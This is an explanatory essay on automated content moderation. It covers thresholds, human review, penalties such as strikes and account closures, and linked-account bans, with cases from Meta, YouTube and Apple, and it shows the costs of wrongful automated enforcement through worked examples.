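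The platform needs a higher threshold for closing accounts than for hiding posts. If it used 0.2 for both, the software would close accounts that were almost 80% likely to be innocent, and if it used 0.99, the software would leave up posts that were 98% likely to be harmful. When the probability of harm is 0.6, the platform should hide the post and leave the account open.

The formula needs a calibrated probability for the right question. A score of 0.99 for a photograph does not mean the account's owner is 99% likely to have knowingly broken a rule, as Mark Russo's case showed.

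### Whether the costs can be compared

A platform that automates a decision has to weigh wrongful actions against missed violations, even though the two harms have no common unit and fall on different people. Nobody can say how many lost email accounts are as bad as one child whose abuse continues. Yet by setting any threshold t, the platform treats a wrongful action as t ÷ (1 − t) times as bad as a missed violation. At 0.5 the two mistakes count equally, and at 0.7 a wrongful action counts about 2.3 times as much. Chance and Chang used these two thresholds to convert scores into verdicts for their audit. That is harmless in research, but a platform that adopted such a threshold out of habit would be making a moral choice without discussing it.

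A rough comparison can also be useful. A platform may not know exactly how much damage each action does, but if it knows that closing an account does far more damage than hiding a post and prevents no more harm, it knows that closure needs a higher threshold.

The objection is harder to answer when it concerns whose losses count. Bachar and colleagues estimated the cost of an undetected mistake from the customers a business would lose. By that measure, wrongly closing the account of someone who pays nothing costs a platform very little, even if the person loses years of photographs. A platform may also owe people some things regardless of the total losses, such as a chance to answer an accusation before they lose everything in their account. It can respect these obligations by limiting what the software may do, for example by never letting it close an account automatically, whatever the score.

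The same formula supports very low thresholds where children or lives are at risk. If missing an abusive image is 99 times as bad as wrongly blocking an innocent photograph, the threshold for blocking is 0.01, so blocking is justified even when flags are correct only 8% of the time. In the breast cancer case, the Oversight Board accepted that swift automatic removal may be necessary for child abuse images and for intimate images shared without consent, because the harm is immediate and irreparable. It still asked for regular audits and for appeals to be reviewed by a person.

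This is a good argument for blocking the photograph, but not for closing the account. Once the software has blocked the image, closing the account immediately prevents only the harm the owner might do before someone reviews the case, and it hurts an innocent owner far more than blocking the image does. That harm could be terrible if the owner is using the account to contact a child. The risk justifies a very fast review, and perhaps a temporary block on messages, but it is a weak reason to let software close the account permanently.

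### What happened when Meta raised its thresholds

On 7 January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's filters would need "much higher confidence" before removing content. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes him as saying that the filters would focus on illegal and high-severity violations, and that Meta would wait for a user report before acting on lesser ones.

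In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of items a day and estimated that one or two in ten of those removals may have been mistakes, not counting action against large spam attacks. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes the changes it made to reduce such mistakes. The company switched off overly error-prone automated systems while it worked on them, gave others more signals, raised thresholds and sometimes required several reviews before a removal. For teenagers, it continued to hide some less severe content, such as bullying, without waiting for someone to report it.

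Meta says it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* puts the reduction at more than 75%. But a company that removes less will usually make fewer mistakes, as Social Media Today pointed out, and Meta was removing much less. It acted on 3.4 million hateful posts on Facebook in the first quarter of 2025, the lowest figure since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* gives 7.4 million for the same quarter a year earlier. That drop alone would more than halve the mistakes in this category if the share of wrong removals stayed the same.

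That share probably improved somewhat. Meta later estimated that about one removal in ten worldwide was wrong, the low end of the range it gave in December 2024. Some hateful posts also stayed up because Meta had relaxed its rules. The digital rights group EFF criticised the company for allowing more anti-LGBTQ+ speech.

Harmful content increased in some areas. Meta tracks it through prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. In the first quarter of 2025, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, or roughly 250,000 more views per billion, partly because of the work to reduce mistakes. It rose again in the second quarter, which Meta attributed to its changes and took steps to limit.

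The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) warned that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas, including hate speech and bullying, but the removal figures show that it did not stop. However, prevalence may understate the damage because it does not count posts that the relaxed rules now allow, and a bullying post can seriously harm its target even if few people see it. The digital rights organisation SMEX also argues that user reports are generally less reliable than automated enforcement because they depend on individual judgement and people use the reporting tools inconsistently.

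The later figures are harder to interpret. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes further rises in prevalence largely to new reviewer training and procedures, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples. On Facebook, the prevalence of violent and graphic content then fell from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% in the last quarter of 2025, after Meta adjusted its detection technology. By the second quarter of 2026 it had risen to 0.20–0.21%, which Meta attributed to real-world events. This is about three times the level before January 2025, but the change in labelling makes it impossible to tell how much of the increase came from the higher thresholds.

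A better classifier, unlike a higher threshold, can reduce both kinds of mistake. Nudity on Facebook may be an example. Its prevalence fell from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits language models that closed gaps in enforcement. About 91% of all Facebook removals were correct at the end of that period, so there is no sign that Meta achieved this by removing more innocent posts, although that summary gives no separate figure for nudity.

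## Which decisions a person reviews first

Meta's mid-2026 figure implies that about 9% of Facebook's removals are wrong, so it matters whether a person catches a mistake before it hurts anyone. Large platforms can't have a person check every decision first. Depending on the case, they let software act at once, hold an item, temporarily restrict an account or wait for a person's approval.

### Before or after the penalty

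Letting software act first and having a person review the case later suits material that does most of its damage in the first few hours, such as a scam link. It fails when the review comes too late to help. On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, during its national day of action. The account was down for about 90 minutes, and its administrators could not get back in for several hours, according to Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*. A 90-minute suspension would do little harm on most days, but this one came at the height of the events, when the coalition most needed the account. Meta's spokesman first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he said that security software had reacted to an AI tool that was reading profiles and posts in bursts.

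A deadline for the review limits the damage. During Brazil's 2026 presidential election, Meta told the electoral court that a person would check any automatic block on a presidential campaign's advertising account within two hours (Savarese, 2026, *Meta tells Brazil's electoral court it treats Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro equally*). Two campaigns were left in the race, so this was easy to staff. The same promise to millions of ordinary users would be much harder to keep, and it would mean little unless a block lapsed when nobody reviewed it in time.

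A platform can also hold an item before anyone sees it. Meta reviews all advertisements before publication and automatically holds their distribution for 24 hours. YouTube lets channel owners hold comments until they approve them, so the reviewers are people who know the audience. By holding an item, the platform accuses nobody, and it has no penalty to reverse if the item turns out to follow the rules. But a day's delay can ruin a news report or a call to a protest. Holds also grow longer when reviewers can't keep up. If 100,000 items arrive each day and reviewers clear 90,000, the backlog reaches 300,000 after 30 days, and a new item waits more than three days.

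Temporary restrictions on an account work best against hijacking, because a hijacker can do a lot of harm in an hour and the real owner probably wants the account frozen. The platform can stop the account from posting or sending messages while its owner keeps access to email and photos. This fails if the restriction covers too much, as when Google locked Noah Dunnagan out of everything for about two days. It can also fail because of a bug, as when one at Discord turned a pause on uploads into a ban.

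An innocent user loses nothing while waiting for review only if a person must approve the action before it takes effect. YouTube requires this approval for videos that users report. But real violations stay online until a reviewer reaches them, and enforcement stops if the reviewers are absent.

Suppose software flags 100 posts, 80 of which break the rules, and review takes 48 hours. If the platform removes the posts first, the 20 that follow the rules are offline for a total of 960 hours. If it waits for approval, the 80 that break the rules stay online for a total of 3,840 hours. The better choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does per hour. Cutting review time to two hours would reduce either total by 96%, so hiring enough reviewers reduces the harm under both arrangements.

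### Which case comes first

Google gives priority to reports from YouTube's Priority Flaggers, the organisations and government agencies in a special reporting programme, because their reports lead to action more often than those of the average user. That is a good way to find violations quickly, but it does not help people who are already under a mistaken penalty. For them, a sensible measure of urgency is:

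harm of each day's wait = chance that the penalty is wrong × harm it does per day

Suppose a suspended account has a 10% chance of being innocent and the suspension does 50 units of harm a day, while a hidden post has a 40% chance of being innocent and hiding it does 1 unit. The expected harm from waiting is 5 units a day for the account and 0.4 for the post, so a reviewer should take the account first, even though the post is more likely to be innocent.

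Software can shorten the review queue without punishing anyone. In 2025 Meta used language models to remove posts from the queue when it was sure they broke no rule, according to EMARKETER. This gives reviewers more time for the posts that probably do break the rules. A mistake leaves a harmful post online, but it cannot cause an innocent person to lose an account.

### What makes a review real

A reviewer who approves every proposed penalty only delays it. Reviewers need enough time for each case. Twenty seconds may be enough to recognise a spam link, but not to work out why a parent photographed a child's rash. They also need to see the caption, the surrounding messages and some of the account's history, although this lets a stranger read more of someone's private material. They need the authority to reject the software's proposal or pass the case to a specialist, without a supervisor counting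 every disagreement against them. Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* describes a system that keeps sensitive posts about activism and journalism with the company's most specialised reviewers.

A human reviewer may defer to the software even when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 45%. Content moderators may well defer more, because they usually have much less training than radiologists and less time for each case, though those who see the software make mistakes every day may learn to distrust it.

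Suppose a platform's software proposes 1,000 terminations, 100 of them against innocent people. A reviewer who judged every case independently would clear 90 of those 100. If the reviewer instead accepts the software's proposal without judging the case half the time, 45 innocent people keep their accounts and 55 lose them. The platform could still truthfully say that a person reviewed every termination.

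It is hard to tell from a single case whether a reviewer deferred to the earlier decision. The BBC, as quoted by Slashdot, described an Instagram user whose ban a human moderator reportedly double-checked and upheld in June. Instagram restored the account at the end of July and apologised. The moderator may have trusted the earlier decision, or may have looked carefully and misjudged the case.

Platforms can test for it, though. They can hide the score and the proposed penalty until the reviewer has given a first opinion, and they can add cases they know are innocent to the queue. If a reviewer approves penalties in many of those cases, the review isn't working.

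### When YouTube sent its reviewers home

In March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, YouTube had to run with far fewer reviewers. It announced that software would now remove some videos without human review, and warned that some videos would be removed by mistake and that appeals would take longer. Facebook and Twitter gave similar warnings, according to Michigan Public (2020). EFF responded with an article titled *Automated Moderation Must be Temporary, Transparent and Easily Appealable* (York and McSherry, 2020).

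YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains why the company chose to enforce more broadly and accept more wrongful removals. Limiting enforcement to what its remaining reviewers could handle would have kept decisions accurate but left more harmful videos online. YouTube chose to accept lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, and removals in those areas more than tripled. The child safety removals included dares and challenges that people had posted innocently.

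The appeal figures below come from The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*:

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 or 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
| Overturn rate | about 25% | about 50% |

Tubefilter (2020) reports 6.1 million removals for the first quarter, and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports 5.6 million. The lower number fits YouTube's statement that removals more than doubled.

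People appealed about 3% of removals in both quarters, so appeals grew roughly in line with removals. But the share of appealed decisions that YouTube reversed (the overturn rate) doubled, so the number of reinstated videos almost quadrupled.

The true number of mistakes is probably well above the 161,000 reinstated videos, because about 97% of removals drew no appeal. It is not necessarily as high as 5.7 million, or half of all removals, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they are innocent. But it could be large. According to YouTube, reviewers in an ordinary quarter found that millions of videos flagged by its software broke no rule. Without the reviewers, some videos of this kind would have come down.

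YouTube did not issue strikes for videos it removed without human review, unless it was very confident that they broke the rules. An innocent creator could therefore lose a video without moving closer to losing the channel. YouTube also left some unreviewed videos up but kept them out of search results, recommendations and the homepage.

YouTube brought more reviewers back in September 2020. *Why YouTube Had To Replace AI With Humans For Pandemic Content Moderation* (Low, 2020) includes the explanation that Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, gave the Financial Times. He said the software was good at identifying potentially harmful videos but often less good at deciding which ones to remove, especially for hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation. He still valued its speed in removing videos before anyone saw them.

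Facebook made the opposite choice and removed less. Its removals for child sexual abuse fell by almost half and those for suicide-related content by 79%, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*. People are unlikely to have suddenly posted so much less of this material, so much of it probably stayed online. A platform that requires human approval needs a plan for when its reviewers cannot work.

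The figures from this episode cannot isolate the effect of removing the human check. When YouTube lost reviewers, it also lowered how certain it had to be before removing content in some areas, and the pandemic may have changed what people uploaded. The software of 2020 was also much less capable than today's language models.

### Meta moves reviews to language models

On 19 March 2026, Meta announced that AI would take over more of its enforcement over the next few years. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the company would cut back on contractors, who had long supplied many of its reviewers. Meta said that people would keep a key role in the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Neither example means that a person will review an account before Meta closes it.

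Wallace, citing the Financial Times, reports that by June language models had replaced people for about half of review requests, and that Meta aimed for 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), some employees thought the company was moving too quickly and measuring performance poorly, which Meta denied.

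The criticism continued in November, when the Guardian described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). Employees also told the newspaper that the new systems struggled with nuance, particularly outside English (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Employees who have lost colleagues have reason to be critical, but they also see mistakes that outsiders do not.

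### What Meta's percentages compare

Meta supported the March announcement with an early test on adult sexual solicitation. The AI found twice as much violating material as Meta's review teams and reduced the rate of mistakes by more than 60%. That is a large improvement, but a test on one category provides little evidence of how the AI would handle satire, hate speech or account closures.

In July, Meta's spokesman said that the new tools made 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and caught 10% more violations, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026). The same figures had appeared in June. In November, Meta specified that the 13% was an average and covered mistakes made "when enforcing against violating content".

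Both percentages are relative. If reviewers make 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, a system that makes 13% fewer would make 87. If reviewers make 10, it would make about 9. Meta did not publish the reviewers' error rate with the claim, so nobody outside the company can tell which example is closer to the actual figures. It also did not give the number of cases, the languages and rules they covered, or separate results for removing posts and closing accounts.

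Test results also depend on who decided which answers were correct. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) explains that the company compares a system's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers" before using it. That is a demanding standard if those reviewers are right. But heise reports that Meta also trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. If both sets of decisions contain the same kind of mistake, the model will reproduce it and the test will count it as correct.

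The claim may still be true. Language models can consider more context than older classifiers, and at Meta's scale a 13% reduction would spare many people. The wrongful bans in the news do not disprove it, since Meta said its older tools had banned all five accounts that The New York Times raised with it in July.

Yet even if the average is right, the harm can grow, because an average counts a hidden post and a closed account as one mistake each. Suppose reviewers and an AI system each make a million decisions, and wrongly closing an account does 99 times as much harm as wrongly hiding a post:

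| | Posts wrongly hidden | Accounts wrongly closed | All mistakes | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 | 19,800 |
| AI system | 8,300 | 400 | 8,700 | 47,900 |

With these invented numbers, the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes but does about 2.4 times as much harm. The AI could just as easily make fewer of the severe mistakes. Meta could settle the question by publishing the error rate for each penalty.

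Mistakes also do more harm when they repeatedly affect the same people. Reviewers have different weaknesses, so a user misjudged by one may be judged correctly by the next. If the same model reviews every case, it may misjudge a user every time because of their dialect or profession.

### The case against relying on people

Human reviewers were never a reliable safeguard. About a quarter of appeals to YouTube succeeded in early 2020, before software had taken over much of the reviewers' work. Google says it allows appeals because its reviewers sometimes make mistakes. In the San Francisco father's case, a Google reviewer apparently confirmed the software's false flag. Unlike software, reviewers also get tired, and they may judge the same post differently on Monday morning and Friday night.

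Another reason to automate reviews, and one of the best, is that the work harms reviewers. Heer quotes the writer Charles Arthur, who observes that critics object both when companies expose people to the worst material online and when they give the work to AI and people lose their jobs. Meta wants AI to take over repetitive reviews of graphic content. If software can reliably recognise a beheading video, it is hard to justify making someone watch it repeatedly.

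Protecting reviewers from disturbing material is a much better reason to automate removals of graphic content than to automate account closures. Most decisions about spam, impersonation or suspected hijacking don't involve such material. When the evidence is disturbing, a platform can blur it, show it in black and white, or let the reviewer start with the account's history. Some reviewers will still have to look at terrible images, but they would see far fewer if they reviewed only cases where a user could lose an account they care about.

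### How many reviewers it would take

Suppose software proposes 100,000 terminations a day and a person spends five minutes on each. The reviews would take about 8,300 hours a day. If a reviewer can do six hours of careful work in a shift, the platform needs about 1,400 people on duty each day, or about 1,950 employees working five days a week, not counting cover for holidays or sick leave. Requiring a second opinion on every case would double the staff needed.

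At an assumed $20 an hour, reviewing each case once would cost about $61 million a year, or about 0.03% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. YouTube's 12 million terminations in 2025 averaged only about 33,000 a day.

Meta acted against 1.1 billion fake accounts on Facebook in the last quarter of 2025, or about 12 million a day. Having a person review each one first, at five minutes per account, would take a million hours a day and about 166,000 people on duty, mostly for accounts that nobody would miss.

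A platform can have people review the established accounts and let software close the throwaway ones. If 2% of the 100,000 proposed terminations concern established accounts, a person could spend half an hour on each of those 2,000 cases, six times as long as before. This would take 1,000 hours a day, or about 170 people on duty. Scammers would then have more reason to buy or hijack old accounts, so the platform would still need to be able to freeze an account while a person reviewed it.

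## Choosing the penalty: removal, strikes, termination and linked accounts

Once a platform has found a violation, it has to choose a penalty. The most severe is termination. Meta and YouTube both close accounts when a user collects too many strikes or commits a single violation that is grave enough.

### Strikes that add up

YouTube says it usually gives only a warning for a first violation. The next violation brings a strike and a one-week ban on uploading and live streaming. A second strike within 90 days of the first brings a two-week ban on posting, and a third in the same period can lead YouTube to terminate the channel. Each strike expires after 90 days. The warning also expires if the creator takes a short training course and doesn't break the same rule again for 90 days. Deleting a video doesn't remove its strike. YouTube counts copyright strikes separately.

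Facebook allows more violations but remembers them for longer, since its strikes last a year. The usual steps, from Meta's *Restricting accounts*, are:

| Strikes | Usual restriction on Facebook |
|---|---|
| 1 | Warning |
| 2 to 6 | No access to some features, such as posting in groups, for a limited time |
| 7 | No posting or commenting for 1 day |
| 8 | The same for 3 days |
| 9 | The same for 7 days |
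| 10 or more | The same for 30 days |

Users who keep breaking Meta's rules after repeated restrictions lose their accounts, but Meta gives no fixed number of strikes at which this happens. Not every removal leads to a strike. For instance, people who post their own financial details don't receive one, because Meta removes those posts to protect them from fraud.

Strikes are meant to separate careless users from persistent offenders, and most people who get one seem to be careless. In 2019, 94% of those who received a first strike on YouTube never received a second, according to YouTube's *Making our strikes system clear and consistent*. Closing channels after one ordinary violation would therefore mostly have removed people who were not going to repeat it. The figure does not prove that the strike changed anyone's behaviour, because some of these users may have stopped uploading.

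Meta has also moved towards education. It now asks users with a first strike to take a training course, which removes the strike, and they can do this again after a year without a violation. Serious violations, such as sexual exploitation, don't qualify (The Washington Times, 2024). Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* reports a survey in which over 44% of Instagram respondents said they hadn't known the rule, and over 36% said Meta had misunderstood their post. People who have just lost a post have a reason to give either answer, because both make them look less at fault. Still, training is an odd remedy for users whose posts Meta did misunderstand, because they clear their record by studying a rule they didn't break.

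### One grave violation

Meta closes an account after a single post if the violation is severe enough, such as child sexual exploitation. It also closes accounts held by certain people, such as convicted sex offenders. According to Meta's *Disabling accounts*, it may also close an account because the user liked or saved violating content, or belonged to a group that Meta removed under its more severe policies. YouTube can likewise close a channel after one case of "severe abuse".

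Terminating an account after one accusation removes the protection that strikes give against mistakes. Suppose an innocent user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false accusation in any 90 days. If mistakes are independent, the chance of three false accusations in that period is less than 1 in a billion. When one accusation is enough, the chance of wrongful termination is 1 in 1,000.

A platform can't wait for someone to post child abuse images three times, so some violations have to justify termination on the first offence. Spam is harder to justify as one of them. YouTube's *Channel or account terminations* gives spam as an example of severe abuse, alongside predatory behaviour and pornography. YouTube's spam policies cover financial scams, but also the mass uploading of "low-value" videos, and reasonable people could disagree about which videos are low-value. Closing an account for liking a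 post or joining a group is also risky, because the user may not have seen everything in the group, and Meta may have left the post up for months.

### When one scan produces three strikes

Strikes protect people from mistakes only if the mistakes are spread out over time. Platforms sometimes scan old material again, as Meta did when it removed the Colombian cartoon 16 months after a user posted it. Suppose a platform rescans a channel's 1,000 innocent videos, wrongly flags 0.2% of them, and issues a separate strike for each. The channel gets two false strikes on average. If n is the number of videos and f is the error rate, the chance of exactly k false strikes is:

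P(k) = C(n,k) × f^k × (1 − f)^(n − k)

This gives about a 14% chance of no strikes, 27% of one and 27% of two. The remaining 32% is the chance of three or more, which is enough to lose the channel. The result depends heavily on the size of the library:

| Innocent videos scanned | Average false strikes | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 32% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 99.7% |

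The classifier is equally accurate in every row. A three-strike limit is the same however many videos a channel has, so it is hardest on people who have been uploading for years.

YouTube's initial warning would reduce the risk of wrongful termination, because a creator with a clean record would need four false flags to reach three strikes. The chance of that is about 14% for 1,000 videos. But similar videos tend to produce similar mistakes. If the false flags came in groups of four, the average would still be two per channel, but about 39% of channels would get at least four.

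A better solution is to count all the strikes from one scan as one strike. The channel would still have an 86% chance of a false strike, but a single scan could not take it from a clean record to termination. Meta may do this when it removes several posts at once without notifying the user each time, according to its *Counting strikes*. Meta also issues no strikes for most violations in posts more than 90 days old, or for more severe violations in posts more than four years old. YouTube mentions neither protection in its guide to strikes.

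Someone who really has uploaded 500 violating videos would also benefit, since they would get one strike for all of them. But the platform can still remove every video, and a human reviewer can decide whether the channel exists mainly to break the rules.

### The Oversight Board's first account case

Until June 2026, the Oversight Board had ruled only on individual posts, never on permanent account closures. Its first such decision, *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that Meta closed in 2025. Meta referred the case to the Board.

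The account holder had posted two pictures of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. He had also called her a whore and accused her, without evidence, of sexual activity with a public figure. Of two other posts, one used an anti-gay slur against politicians, and the other called for the deportation of a couple shown apparently having oral sex on public transport.

Meta removed the last two posts soon after they appeared, but it did not promptly review either of the bullseye pictures. The journalist complained to Meta employees she knew, who escalated the matter twice. After the first escalation, Meta removed the sexual accusation and issued a strike. It identified the threats and closed the account only after the second escalation. The account was then close to, but still below, the number of strikes at which Meta routinely closes accounts.

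The Board upheld the closure. It found the threats credible, saw no sign that they were figurative, and thought the man's following made violence more likely. He had also ignored many earlier warnings. The Board concluded that permanent closure was the least intrusive way to keep the journalist safe. The man kept posting on other companies' platforms, but to a much smaller audience, so the closure probably reduced the danger from his followers.

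The Board was much more critical of how Meta reached its decision. It said the delay had exposed the journalist to "intolerable risk", and that a target who knew nobody at Meta would have had no recourse. It also found that Meta's published rules contradict each other. In one place, Meta tells users they may face a 30-day ban on posting after five strikes, and in another that this happens only at ten.

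Those bans do not apply on Instagram. Meta told the Board that it does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its content rules and only stops them from broadcasting live. It had blocked the man's account from live broadcasts ten times, seven of them for 30 days. Some of his violations were ordinary posts, which he could still publish during those blocks. Many Instagram users never broadcast live, and those with 1,000 followers or fewer can't, so the penalty has no effect on them. The Board suggested putting an account in read-only mode for a set period instead.

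The Board found that Meta had no penalty for grave violations between permanently closing an account and letting ordinary strikes accumulate. It also thought Meta's reviewers had too little guidance. They weigh factors such as "user behavior and recent activity", which are so broad that two reviewers could reach opposite decisions on the same account.

The Board received more than 750 public comments that met its terms, most from users who did not understand why they had lost their accounts or who thought Meta was wrong. People with a grievance are the most likely to comment, so the number is weak evidence of how often Meta makes mistakes. Because the case was a pilot, the Board set out principles for the whole industry and made no formal recommendations to Meta.

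### Missed threats and excessive bans

Choosing a penalty involves much less of a trade-off between missed violations and wrongful bans than setting a threshold does. In the Instagram case, Meta quickly caught the slur and the sexual photograph but missed the bullseyes, so the man's strike count poorly reflected how dangerous he was. The same system left the journalist unprotected and denied the man what the Board considered a chance to understand his violations and correct his behaviour before the permanent ban.

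The lack of a middle option can cause both kinds of mistake. Suppose, using the threshold from the earlier example, that a platform should be 99% sure before it closes an account, but only 60% sure before it stops one from posting for 30 days. A reviewer who is 80% sure that a threat is genuine should choose the 30-day ban. If no such ban exists, some reviewers will leave the probable threat unpunished, and others will close the account despite a 20% chance that the threat isn't genuine. This doesn't explain the delay in the journalist's case, since no penalty helps until somebody looks at the post.

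The Oversight Board (2026) made a similar point about elections in October, after Meta suspended the No Kings account in the United States and restricted President Lula's advertising accounts in Brazil. It said Meta's failures suppress political speech and let through content that undermines elections. It asked why No Kings was not in cross-check, a programme that can guarantee human review before Meta acts against important civic accounts. Cross-check would protect No Kings, but it would probably not include a small local protest group.

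On 2 December 2026 the Oversight Board took up an account closure in which a person had made the decision from the start. *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) describes an Instagram account with a racial slur in its name, a profile picture of Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders, and no other content. After two users reported the account, a reviewer found that the picture broke the rules. Meta removed the picture, issued a severe strike against the account, restricted its features and closed the account.

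Meta says that if the photograph had been posted as an ordinary post, it would only have removed the post, but that a profile picture indicates what the account is for. That seems reasonable here, given the name. It would be a bad rule for a history teacher who used the photograph as the profile picture for a page about Romania in the 1940s. Meta acknowledges that it sometimes closes an account over a single profile element.

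### How a penalty reaches other accounts

Closing one channel achieves little if its owner has many others, so platforms look for accounts that belong to the same person. In the journalist's case, Meta also closed the man's other accounts, two of which had targeted her. When YouTube terminates a channel, it bars the owner from using, owning or creating another one. The ban extends to any channel in which the person appears "repeatedly or prominently", even if someone else owns it.

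To find linked accounts, software can look for details they share, such as a device, a payment account, a recovery email address or an administrator. It can then connect any two accounts that share a detail. A cluster of connected accounts may be one person's network.

Platforms rarely publish the details they use to link accounts, because evaders would learn what to change. YouTube's *Link channels to your Content Manager* gives one example. A company that manages many channels cannot add a channel with ties to a terminated AdSense for YouTube account, the account through which YouTube pays creators.

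A shared payment account is strong evidence that accounts have the same owner, since few people send their earnings to a stranger. Other shared details are weaker evidence. Several relatives may use one tablet, and a father may have entered his own address as the recovery contact for three children. A freelance editor may be an administrator of 20 unrelated channels. If software wrongly identifies the editor as the owner, a violation on one channel could put the other 19 at risk.

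Longer chains are even less reliable. Suppose each line on the map is 95% likely to connect two accounts with the same owner, and the errors are independent. An account three lines away from the offender then has about an 86% chance of belonging to that person (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). The original closure may also have been a mistake. If closures are right 98% of the time, closing the distant account is right only about 84% of the time, even though each separate judgement is at least 95% reliable.

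Several people told the Oversight Board that Meta had closed their accounts after strangers had taken them over. If a hijacker signs in to a victim's account from a device used for fraud, that account then shares a device with the accounts involved in the fraud.

A penalty can also extend from a person to an organisation. If someone posts violating content to a Facebook Page they manage, the strike may count against both the person and the Page. Violations that a group's manager approves can count against the group. This gives managers a reason to check posts, but it also penalises members when a manager is careless.

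### The Enderman closures

On 3 November 2025, Enderman, a YouTuber with more than 350,000 subscribers who makes videos about Windows, posted a video titled "My channel is getting terminated". YouTube had already closed his second channel, Andrew. PiunikaWeb's *youtube ai error terminates enderman channel* (2025) quotes the termination email, which said that Andrew was "linked to a channel" that YouTube had terminated over copyright strikes. That channel was Japanese, and Enderman said he had nothing to do with it. YouTube then closed his main channel.

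Other creators reported the same supposed link, including Scrachit Gaming, which had 402,000 subscribers and almost 3,000 uploads. YouTube restored that channel on the day its owner complained, according to SlashGear's *A Popular Tech YouTuber Was Banned*, and Enderman later got his channels back too.

Enderman blamed AI, but YouTube denied that automated enforcement had decided the terminations. In a statement on 13 November, it said it uses software and people to find and close related channels, and its systems had no bugs or known issues (PPC Land's *youtube addresses creator concerns on content moderation and appeals*). YouTube had just reviewed hundreds of complaints from social media and reversed only a handful of terminations. It did not say which shared detail had connected these channels to the Japanese one.

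YouTube's denial may well be true, but it is not very reassuring. Even if people approved the closures, several established creators lost their channels over a link that YouTube soon abandoned. The reviewers may have seen only the software's conclusion that the channels were related, not the evidence for it. Even without a bug, software can connect strangers who happen to share a detail.

A platform should investigate a link between accounts before terminating them for it. YouTube could have stopped the linked channels from uploading for a few days, told the owners which channel it thought they controlled and what connected them, and let them respond. A spammer would gain little from a few more days with a frozen channel. A creator could explain, for example, that the shared administrator was a freelancer. An owner who isn't given these details has to prove that they don't own a stranger's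 channel, and it is hard to imagine how they could.

### Everything behind one login

In December 2025, Apple locked the account of Paris Buttfield-Addison, an Australian author of more than 20 programming books, soon after a gift card code he tried didn't work. He had bought the $500 Apple gift card from a major retailer to pay for his online storage. He had held the account for about 25 years (Buttfield-Addison, 2025).

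Gruber (2025) describes an Apple developer who lost his entire iCloud account and his library of purchases. He could no longer reach terabytes of family photographs or thousands of dollars' worth of software and media. His devices signed him out of Apple's messaging service, and he estimated that $30,000 of hardware no longer worked properly. He also depended on the account for his work.

This can happen because several services use the same login to confirm who the user is before opening their email, files or purchases. Other companies may also send sign-in codes to the same email address or phone number. If the platform disables the login, every service that relies on it can fail at once, including ones that had nothing to do with the violation, which is how the San Francisco father lost his phone service.

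Apple's staff told Buttfield-Addison that they had blocked only the part of his account that handles media and services. The block had wider effects because his devices and services depended on that part in ways that even Apple's advisers did not seem to understand. He could not sign out of iCloud or download his photographs. He also could not use Apple's system for submitting documents to prove where he had bought the card, because it required an Apple login.

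A senior adviser suggested that he open a new account. He feared that Apple would connect it with the locked one and close it for evading the ban, a reasonable fear for anyone whose devices could identify them. Ordinary support staff told him that escalating the case would not change the result. After several technology writers covered the story, an employee in Apple's executive relations team took up the case, and Apple restored the account on 18 December. The employee told him that someone had apparently already redeemed the card, and that this had affected his account.

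He suspected an automated fraud check, though Apple did not confirm that. Either way, it was reasonable to be suspicious of a used gift card. But Apple did not need to lock his photographs to prevent gift card fraud. It could have refused the card and blocked further gift cards until he produced a receipt, which he had.

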